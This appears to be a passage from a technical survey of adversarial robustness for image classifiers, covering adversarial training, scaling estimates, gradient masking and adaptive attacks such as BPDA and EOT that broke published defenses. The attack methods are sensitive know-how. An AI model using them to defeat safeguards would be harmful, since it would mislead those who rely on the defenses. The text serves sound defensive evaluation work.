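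Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's perturbations and PGD's dropped from 0.82 to zero. The training attack had become harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean images. A weak test such as three-step PGD would not have revealed the problem, because accuracy under it rose to 86%.

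Training doesn't correct this collapse because the training loss has almost no slope that would lead gradient descent back to robust weights. Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from earlier in the run, which was still robust. Along the straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%.

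Other researchers describe the cause differently. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, points to "abnormal" examples, for which the FGSM step lowers the loss instead of raising it. Training on these examples distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a pattern that a network has learned to respond to regardless of the rest of the image. Both accounts are compatible with Pan's, which concerns the weights rather than the images.

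*SORA* (2026) lists the usual remedies, including a random starting point for FGSM, larger random noise, and step sizes that adapt during training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty fast methods using the same networks and training schedule, with no extra data. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
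|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
| FGSM with larger noise (N-FGSM) | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 minutes |
| LIET, a recent single-step method | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here, probably because the benchmark keeps the weights that did best against PGD on a validation set, and those would predate any collapse. FGSM with a random start is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three runs. The fast methods also average their weights, so the fair comparison is with the last row rather than with plain PGD, which LIET beats by a wide margin. The best fast methods come within about half a point of PGD in that row, with well under half the computation.

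Pan later combined a single-step method with a safeguard that replaces the weights with their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on the validation set drops more than 8 points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the safeguard, but none did with it, and robust accuracy then averaged 50.45%. The timing of the reset matters a great deal. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch and reduced the final robust accuracy from 50.61% to 7.94%. Four runs are also too few to rule out further collapses, and the safeguard does not work for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually drift too.

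### TRADES

Training only on attacked images gives the trainer no direct control over accuracy on clean images. TRADES, a method that Hongyang Zhang and others introduced in 2019, provides that control by separating two kinds of error under attack. In the first, the network misclassifies the clean image. In the second, it classifies the clean image correctly, but a permitted perturbation changes the label. If a network misclassifies 50 of 1,000 clean images and an attacker can change the labels of another 350, its error under attack is 40%, with 5 percentage points from the first kind and 35 from the second.

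The TRADES loss has a term for each:

L(x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ).

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ. The second term penalizes the network only for changing its answer under attack and doesn't involve the correct label. β sets the size of the penalty.

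For example, a network choosing between two classes might give the correct one a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% on the attacked image. The first term is then 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. A less confident network that gives 60% on both images has a first term of 0.51 and no divergence. With β = 1, the first network has the lower total, 0.33 against 0.51. With β = 5, its total rises to 1.24, while the second network's stays at 0.51.

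A larger β should therefore lower clean accuracy and raise robustness, but in practice robustness can stop improving. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered its clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and its robust accuracy from 71.22% to 70.69%. Earlier work had found β = 5 best for WideResNets, the wide convolutional networks that most of this research uses.

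### Robust overfitting and synthetic images

Training for too long can reduce robustness even with a strong attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a typical training run for a ResNet-18 on ten-step PGD. Robust accuracy on test images jumps at epoch 100, when the learning rate first drops, and then declines for the rest of the run. This decline is called robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is gradual and doesn't depend on a weak training attack. Lin argues that in both cases the network memorizes particular training patterns too thoroughly.

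One remedy is to stop training early, or to keep the weights that did best on a validation set. Averaging the weights over recent steps helps further. In Pan and Yao's experiments, which already kept the best weights from each run, averaging raised the robust accuracy of PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5% but lowered clean accuracy by three points.

More data helps most, as expected if robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers train a diffusion model on them and use it to generate millions more. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images used to train one vision transformer and measured its robustness with 40-step PGD. Trained only on original images, it had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy. With 90% generated images, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Training on generated images alone gave almost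 the same results as the 90% mix.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, tracks this progress on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The three middle entries all use a WideResNet-70-16, but details of their training differ.

| Model | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD training | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 (at 7.9/255) | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
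| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 50 million, from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy when the synthetic images were added to the training data. Much of the early loss of clean accuracy must therefore have come from a lack of data rather than an unavoidable conflict between the two goals.

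Pan and Yao warn that very large synthetic sets may inflate the scores, because these sets make training and test data less distinct. They excluded such sets from their benchmark for this reason.

### The best current results

The model in the last row of the table still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026. MeanSparse has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but a different attack lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%. Wu and colleagues report 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for their largest vision transformer, which is not on the leaderboard. Under attack, the best CIFAR-10 models still misclassify about a quarter of the test images, nearly a decade after the first PGD-trained networks.

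On ImageNet, researchers normally use a smaller limit of 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the top ImageNet model at 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. It also uses MeanSparse, so its robust accuracy may be too high. The two data sets' figures are hard to compare, since ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes but the attacker's limit is half as large.

### How far more computing power could take it

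To estimate what larger networks and more data could achieve, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images, the loss under attack is

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E.

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is what remains when both are unlimited. The same form fits the training of language models. The new part is that B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images, which the team measured by how far their statistics differ from those of real images. For images as good as real ones, the fit gives

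L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48.

A second fit gives robust accuracy as about 1.2575 − 0.7496·L, where L is the loss. Training takes about 7,822·N·D operations. The table applies these formulas to networks with as many parameters as training images, which is close to the most efficient ratio.

| Parameters and images, each | Operations | Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.70 | 73% |
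| 10⁹ | 8 × 10²¹ | 0.61 | 80% |
| 10¹⁰ | 8 × 10²³ | 0.56 | 84% |
| 10¹¹ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 0.52 | 86% |
| 10¹³ | 8 × 10²⁹ | 0.50 | 89% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.48 | 90% |

Each tenfold increase in both quantities takes a hundred times as many operations and brings a smaller gain than the one before. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people, who also got roughly 90% right in their small study, would take about 10³⁰ operations. This is some 700 million times what their best model needed, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. With images from the best generator they had, the plateau would be lower still, at about 84%.

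The formula works well within the range of the experiments. It predicted the results for two sets of synthetic images that the team had left out of the fit. It also implied that the previous record model, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same number of operations, then reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger model.

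The plateau and the figure of 10³⁰ are much less certain, because they are extrapolated far beyond any experiment. No model in the study came near 90%, so the value of E is inferred from a slight bend in curves that were still falling. A change of 0.05 in E moves the plateau by almost four points. Another formula the team fitted to its experiments gives E = 0.52 for perfect images, which would put the plateau at about 87%. The conversion from loss to accuracy might not stay linear either.

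The fit also covers only one family of networks, one training method, one data set and one perturbation limit. A better architecture or training method could change any of the constants, and averaging weights has already produced a large gain for little extra computation. Wu's vision transformer did slightly better than the best WideResNet, but its 75% is still far below the predicted plateau, so it doesn't contradict the prediction. Some of the errors that remain at the plateau may not be failures of the networks, because some attacks change the image so much that people no longer see the original object.

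### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean accuracy without saying how accurate an ordinary model would have been. Bunzel added this comparison for all 186 robust models in four RobustBench rankings. The fairest comparison is with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar architecture.

| Data set and limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap in clean accuracy | Gap, exact matches only |
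|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |

About half of the matches are approximate, because nobody has published the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same design. On CIFAR-100, only ten models have an exact match, and the gap for these is 3.5 points smaller. The ordinary networks' figures come from many sources and training recipes. Some of the robust models were trained on millions of extra images, so the gap may understate how much adversarial training lowers accuracy when both networks learn from the same data.

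The averages include many old models, but even the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ average 93.65% clean accuracy, about 6 points below the best ordinary model of any design. On ImageNet, a harder data set, the same gap is 13 points. Deploying a robust model today therefore still means accepting noticeably more errors on ordinary inputs.

### More data without adversarial training

Extra images help adversarial training substantially, but ordinary networks trained on more images are only slightly more robust. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured how often changing an image that a model had classified correctly made the model misclassify it. On average, attacks succeeded 3.2 percentage points less often with each tenfold increase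 in training data.

But models trained on more data also tend to be larger, and size explains most of the difference. When the team separated the two effects, ten times as much data lowered the attack success rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times as many parameters lowered it by 12.5. At that rate, going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion would lower the success rate by about two points. Data quality seemed to matter more than quantity. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many did no better.

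Even these modest gains were against attacks much easier to withstand than PGD. The attacks were colored masks, color shifts, image corruptions and changes of artistic style, and none used gradients or searched for the worst case.

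## Defenses that block the attack algorithm but leave the weakness

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify attacked inputs correctly, but many other defenses only stopped the usual attacks from finding inputs that the network gets wrong. This is called gradient masking, which makes the model's gradients useless to an attack although adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation limit. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so a model that masks its gradients scores well even if it is not robust.

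### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and others proposed an early and influential defense of this kind in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Logits of 5 and 0 give probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7% at T = 1, but 51.2% and 48.8% at T = 100. The defender works as follows:

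1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, with the recorded probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than a single label. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1", for example, and Papernot's team hoped that such labels would produce a smoother network. They also calculated how fast each probability pᵢ changes with an input value xⱼ, where the z's are the logits:

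∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · pᵢ · Σₗ pₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ).

If the logits stay the same, a higher T makes this slope smaller. The team expected the lower sensitivity to persist in the weights after T went back to 1.

Defensive distillation appeared to work very well against a greedy attack that changes up to 112 pixels to produce a chosen label. At temperature T = 100, it cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Gradients shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰, which the researchers took as a sign that the network had become less sensitive.

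But a network trained at T = 100 can lower its loss by making its logits about 100 times larger, which cancels the division by T. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. When T goes back to 1, logits this large usually make the gradient round to zero, but every adversarial example still fools the network.

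Carlini and Wagner first repaired the greedy attack by dividing the logits by T again before the softmax and making two other small changes. The repaired attack produced the chosen label for 96.4% of MNIST images and changed about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average.

In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner attacked the logits of distilled networks directly with their margin loss and succeeded on every image under all three measures of perturbation size. The ℓ2 perturbations were larger on average than for ordinary networks, at 2.2 instead of 1.76 on MNIST and 0.60 instead of 0.33 on CIFAR-10. But their size was almost uncorrelated with the training temperature T (−0.05), whereas the greedy attack's success rate had fallen steeply as T rose.

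The greedy attack fails even when it uses the logits, because it gives a very unlikely class whose logit rises from −100 to −90 as much weight as an equal change in the leading class. The margin loss avoids this because it depends only on the logits of the target class and the highest-scoring other class.

Nearly all adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified by a wide margin (κ = 40) also transferred to the distilled network. FGSM still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and this result remained unexplained.

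### Three kinds of unusable gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defenses whose design makes the gradients useless to an attacker. They distinguished shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients, and developed attacks that overcome each.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes a step with no useful slope. Suppose a classifier rounds its single input to the nearest 0.1 and subtracts 0.52 to get a score. A positive score means class A and a negative one means class B. The input x = 0.57 rounds to 0.6 and scores 0.08, so the classifier assigns it to class A. The attacker may change it by up to ε = 0.1. A tiny change to 0.57 doesn't change the rounded value, so the true gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

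The solution is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense to compute the output but replaces the awkward step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Here the approximation is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

1. Compute the real score, including the rounding: 0.08.
2. Compute the gradient as if rounding did nothing. The score would then rise by 1 for each unit of x.
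3. Move x down by the full 0.1, to 0.47.
4. Compute the real score again. 0.47 rounds to 0.5 and scores −0.02, so the label is now B.

Any value below 0.55 would have been enough, so the nearest adversarial example was only slightly more than 0.02 away.

The forward pass should use the real defense. Suppose an attacker starts from 0.47, in class B, and ignores the rounding. They would expect 0.53 to score 0.01 and might stop there, but the real classifier rounds it to 0.5 and still assigns it to class B. With BPDA, they would see the failure, continue to 0.55 or beyond, and succeed. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both the forward and backward passes worked far less well on real defenses, and sometimes not at all.

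For a classifier f behind a preprocessing step g that changes images only slightly, the approximation is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

This is enough for JPEG compression or reducing the number of color levels. Other steps need a closer approximation. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that shows which thresholds it exceeds, so that 0.66 on ten levels becomes 1111110000. To approximate this, Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp.

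Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices for every input. One defense resized each ImageNet image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 possible arrangements. A gradient computed for one arrangement may be wrong for the next. The attacker can instead average gradients over a random sample of arrangements at each step, using expectation over transformation (EOT), as in physical attacks. This makes it feasible to attack a large number of arrangements, which the defense's designers had dismissed as computationally impossible. If a random defense also contains a step without a useful gradient, the attacker needs both EOT and BPDA.

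Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defenses that run a network many times in a loop, because the chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the rounds. Over a hundred rounds, a slope of 0.5 per round gives a total slope of about 10⁻³⁰, and a slope of 1.5 per round gives about 4 × 10¹⁷.

Defense-GAN is an example. It uses a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into a realistic image. For each input x, it searches for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, and then classifies G(z) instead of x. Calculating a gradient through this search works badly. Athalye and colleagues avoided it by reparameterization: they looked only at images that the generator can produce, and solved

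minimize ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, so the attacker can leave the search out and compute the gradient through G just once. The method found an adversarial example for every image. The average distortion was 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier.

However, the real search is imperfect and often moved these images to ones that the classifier got right, so BPDA succeeded against the real version only 45% of the time. The defense was stronger than it would have been if its search had worked as intended.

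### Seven of nine defenses

Athalye and colleagues tested defenses from nine papers, accepted in 2018 by the machine learning conference ICLR, that argued, without a proof, that their defenses were robust to white-box attacks. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The table compares accuracy before and after the attacks, with ℓ2 limits given as average distortion per pixel. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 is about 8/255.

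| Defense | Data set and limit | Gradient problem | Accuracy in earlier tests | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | Shattered, some also random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Detector based on nearest neighbors (LID) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Shattered | Designers' own attack never succeeded | 5% |
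| Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Random | One-step attacks only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | Vanishing | Over 95% for the best version | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | None | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | None | 16% | 15% |

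The two defenses that held up both used adversarial training. Combining it with an obfuscating defense did not help. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 80% accuracy in its designers' tests but 30% under BPDA, which is well below the accuracy of PGD training alone. The designers had trained the network on a weak attack, which left it vulnerable to a stronger one.

Breaking the LID detector required neither BPDA nor EOT. The detector flags an image when the distances to its nearest neighbors look unusual, and following the gradient to evade it fails because the neighbors change as the image changes. But Athalye's team ignored the detector and made images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

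The first result for SAP was wrong. SAP randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero, and its designers averaged the output over many runs. The team left out the averaging when they rebuilt the defense, so they had to weaken it to keep its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, report that the original attack fails on the correct version, producing the attacker's chosen label less than half the time even after 10,000 steps.

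Adversarial examples made for a network without stochastic activation pruning (SAP) fooled the same network with SAP 70% of the time, which suggested gradient masking. Dhillon and Carlini therefore used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), running SAP in the forward pass but leaving it out when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. They warn that BPDA often makes attacks less effective, because the gradient it gives is incorrect.

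### Five warning signs

These cases led Athalye and colleagues to a list of results that should make a researcher suspect the attack before crediting the defense:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. An iterative attack can correct its direction as it goes and should do at least as well. If it does worse, it is probably stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. Someone with full access could run the same black-box attack, so the gradients must have misled them.
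- An attack with no perturbation limit fails on some inputs. The attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class, so the true robust accuracy is zero.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. If one of 100,000 random points within the limit has the wrong label, a working search for the highest loss should also have found an error.
- A much larger limit does not increase the success rate. Every perturbation allowed under the smaller limit is still allowed, and the attacker gains many new ones.

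Some of the papers that proposed these defenses reported results suggesting that the defense had blocked the attack without removing the weakness. Adversarial images made for another adversarially trained network reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 67%, while the designers' own white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Against Defense-GAN, an attack with no limit on how much it could change an image succeeded on at most 30% of images.

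Passing all five checks does not prove that a defense is robust, and a defense can mask gradients without any of the components that usually cause masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in fully differentiable models, with no step such as JPEG compression.

Adversarial training can also cause gradient masking. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) found that MNIST networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks mask their gradients against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks (the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes). Their loss under gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks was lower than that of networks trained on those attacks. This fits the earlier result in which Square Attack did far better than PGD against such a network under ℓ2. Training on all three kinds of attack did not remove the masking, because the training objective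 depends only on whether the attack fails, not on why.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense that needed no adversarial training. They called it "Ensemble everything everywhere" and reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. It gives the network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, and attaches a separate classifier to each of several internal layers. A rule called CrossMax then combines their scores:

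1. In each layer, subtract the highest class score from all the others, so that the layer's favorite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract its highest score in any layer.
3. For each class, use its third-highest score across the layers as the final score.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defense aims to prevent any one layer from deciding the result. They also argued that it does not rely on gradient masking. When they started from a blank image and followed the gradient toward "cat", cat-like features appeared. The gradients were evidently usable for optimization, and robust networks often have interpretable gradients like these.

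In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the model with the official code, which gave slightly lower figures. They found severe gradient masking. The loss surface was full of spikes, but it was much smoother when they held the random noise fixed, so the noise had caused most of the spikes. They also modified the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, yet the original attack found one for only 60% of images.

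Their main technique was to replace CrossMax with a simple average, attack that model, and use the resulting images against the original model. The table shows how accuracy on 100 test images at ε = 8/255 fell as they improved the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, but attacking the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
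| With gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a modified Auto-PGD, image by image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Every technique in the table was already known. The interpretable gradients were real, but they turned out to be poor evidence of robustness.

This rebuttal also needed a correction. Fort found a bug in its first version, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, that allowed perturbations up to ten times the limit. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program that has no information about the attack.

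### Purification with diffusion models

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both tried to clean an image before classifying it. Better image generators revived this idea, which researchers call adversarial purification. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images a little at a time, and it can generate new images by starting from pure noise. DiffPure, a defense by Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, uses one as follows:

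1. Mix the input with random noise: x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, where α is between 0 and 1.
2. Run the diffusion model to remove the noise step by step.
3. Give the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier.

Purification adds noise to the image, which is meant to drown out the perturbation but leave the object recognizable. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. Too much noise destroys the content, so the defender has to choose an intermediate amount. Purification works with existing classifiers and doesn't require the defender to choose an attack in advance.

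Nie and colleagues reported 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, compared with 65.24% robust accuracy for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data. They tested against adaptive attacks, using both AutoAttack and EOT. Because computing an exact gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, they used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. This method needs little memory, but its gradient is only as accurate as the numerical solver.

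Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used fewer, larger denoising steps when computing the gradient, so they could apply the chain rule directly. With this gradient, PGD with EOT reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% for the same attack with adjoint gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced it to 46.88% with a different attack. Papers on other purifiers had relied on BPDA, which was even more misleading than adjoint gradients. The table gives Lee and Kim's results for three diffusion-type purifiers and DISCO, which uses another kind of model.

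| Defense | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

BPDA broke PixelDefend but failed against diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that JPEG compression and blurring leave an image nearly unchanged, so BPDA can approximate them well with the identity function. Diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, which makes that approximation poor. AutoAttack was also too weak, leaving DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy in Lee and Kim's tests.

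Later work lowered the figures further, partly by changing what counts as a successful attack. Because purification is random, the same image may get the right label once and a wrong one the next time. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of a wrong label. The image would usually pass a single test, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that tests with one purification understate this risk. They also argued that averaging gradients over all random draws can misdirect the attack, and that it should concentrate on the vulnerable draws.

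Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, agreed about resubmission but not about averaging. They found errors in every earlier program for computing exact gradients through diffusion purifiers, including the one used for DiffHammer. For example, some programs used slightly different time steps in the forward and backward passes, and others averaged too few random draws. With these errors fixed, ordinary gradient attacks did better than the specialized ones, and robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. An image counts as broken here if any of several purifications fails, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 46.84%.

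A defender can respond by purifying several copies of the image and taking a majority vote. Kassis and colleagues found that this restored some robustness to attacks within the usual norm limits. A different attack, which changes broad areas of the image smoothly, brought accuracy close to zero even with voting. That attack isn't bound by those limits, so it refutes a broader claim than the one Nie's team tested.

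Defenses are hard to evaluate partly because attacks on them can be slow. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that an attack on a diffusion purifier processed about 16 images a day on an A100 data-center processor. A defense that only slows attacks is easy to mistake for a robust one, because few researchers have enough computing time to run the attack to the end. Athalye's team had already objected to counting this as robustness, because an adversarial example that takes ten seconds to find instead of one is just as close to the original input.

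The same problem appears in newer purifiers. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) describes one that repeatedly adjusts the image toward what is plausible under a diffusion model at several noise levels. The paper reports that attacks can severely overstate the purifier's robustness if they don't differentiate correctly through this loop, so its own tests keep the loop in the gradient calculation and average over the random draws.

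*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on images of web pages that AI agents use to make decisions. The attack computes exact gradients through every denoising step. To check whether it ran long enough, the paper extended it to 180 steps on 20 web-shop pages. This lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, so the shorter attack had clearly missed adversarial examples on the second. In a separate check for gradient masking on 10 pages, accuracy fell to 30% and 35% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 128/255. Changes that large can turn any page a uniform gray, leaving the agent nothing on which to base a decision. Unless the agent could score 30% by guessing, even this attack probably missed some adversarial examples.

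## Testing a defense against attacks designed for it

A claim that a model is robust covers every permitted perturbation, so one successful attack refutes it for the input attacked. A failed attack shows only that one search, with its particular settings, found nothing, and no number of failed attacks proves robustness. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that researchers should try as hard as they can to break their own defense and publish it only if they fail.

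The most informative test is an adaptive attack, which someone designs after the defense is final, knowing how it works. Computer security researchers have long assumed that attackers know a system's design, since such secrets tend to leak. Nasr and colleagues also put no tight limit on computing power, because a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors is not secure in practice, unlike a code that would take existing computers too long to break.

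Researchers usually run several attacks and should combine the results image by image. Suppose a model classifies 500 of 1,000 images correctly under one attack and 480 under another. If the attacks succeed on partly different images, the model might classify only 430 correctly under both. Its robust accuracy is then at most 43%, because an attacker could try both attacks on each image and use whichever worked. The stronger attack alone would give 48%.

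### Ten detectors and thirteen defenses

Some defenses add a detector that rejects inputs that look adversarial, rather than trying to classify them correctly. These detectors often rely on a statistical peculiarity of the images that standard attacks produce. An attacker who knows about the detector has to find an input that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. This is harder than causing a wrong label alone, but Carlini and Wagner did it for ten published detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

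In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that almost no papers on defenses included adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and almost all did by 2020. They tested thirteen of the newer defenses from leading machine learning conferences, each based on a different idea, and broke all of them, although nearly all had been published with adaptive tests. In most cases accuracy fell to the level of a model with no such defense. The designers of twelve defenses accepted the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

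The attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to a new defense that worked differently.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input can switch many values on or off and make the output jump. Its designers had tested it with PGD for at most 40 steps and with adversarial images made for other networks. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss jumped up and down instead of rising, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the loss near a few images and found that it was almost flat over very short distances, with sudden jumps in between. The gradient at a point therefore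 gave no information about the loss beyond the next jump.

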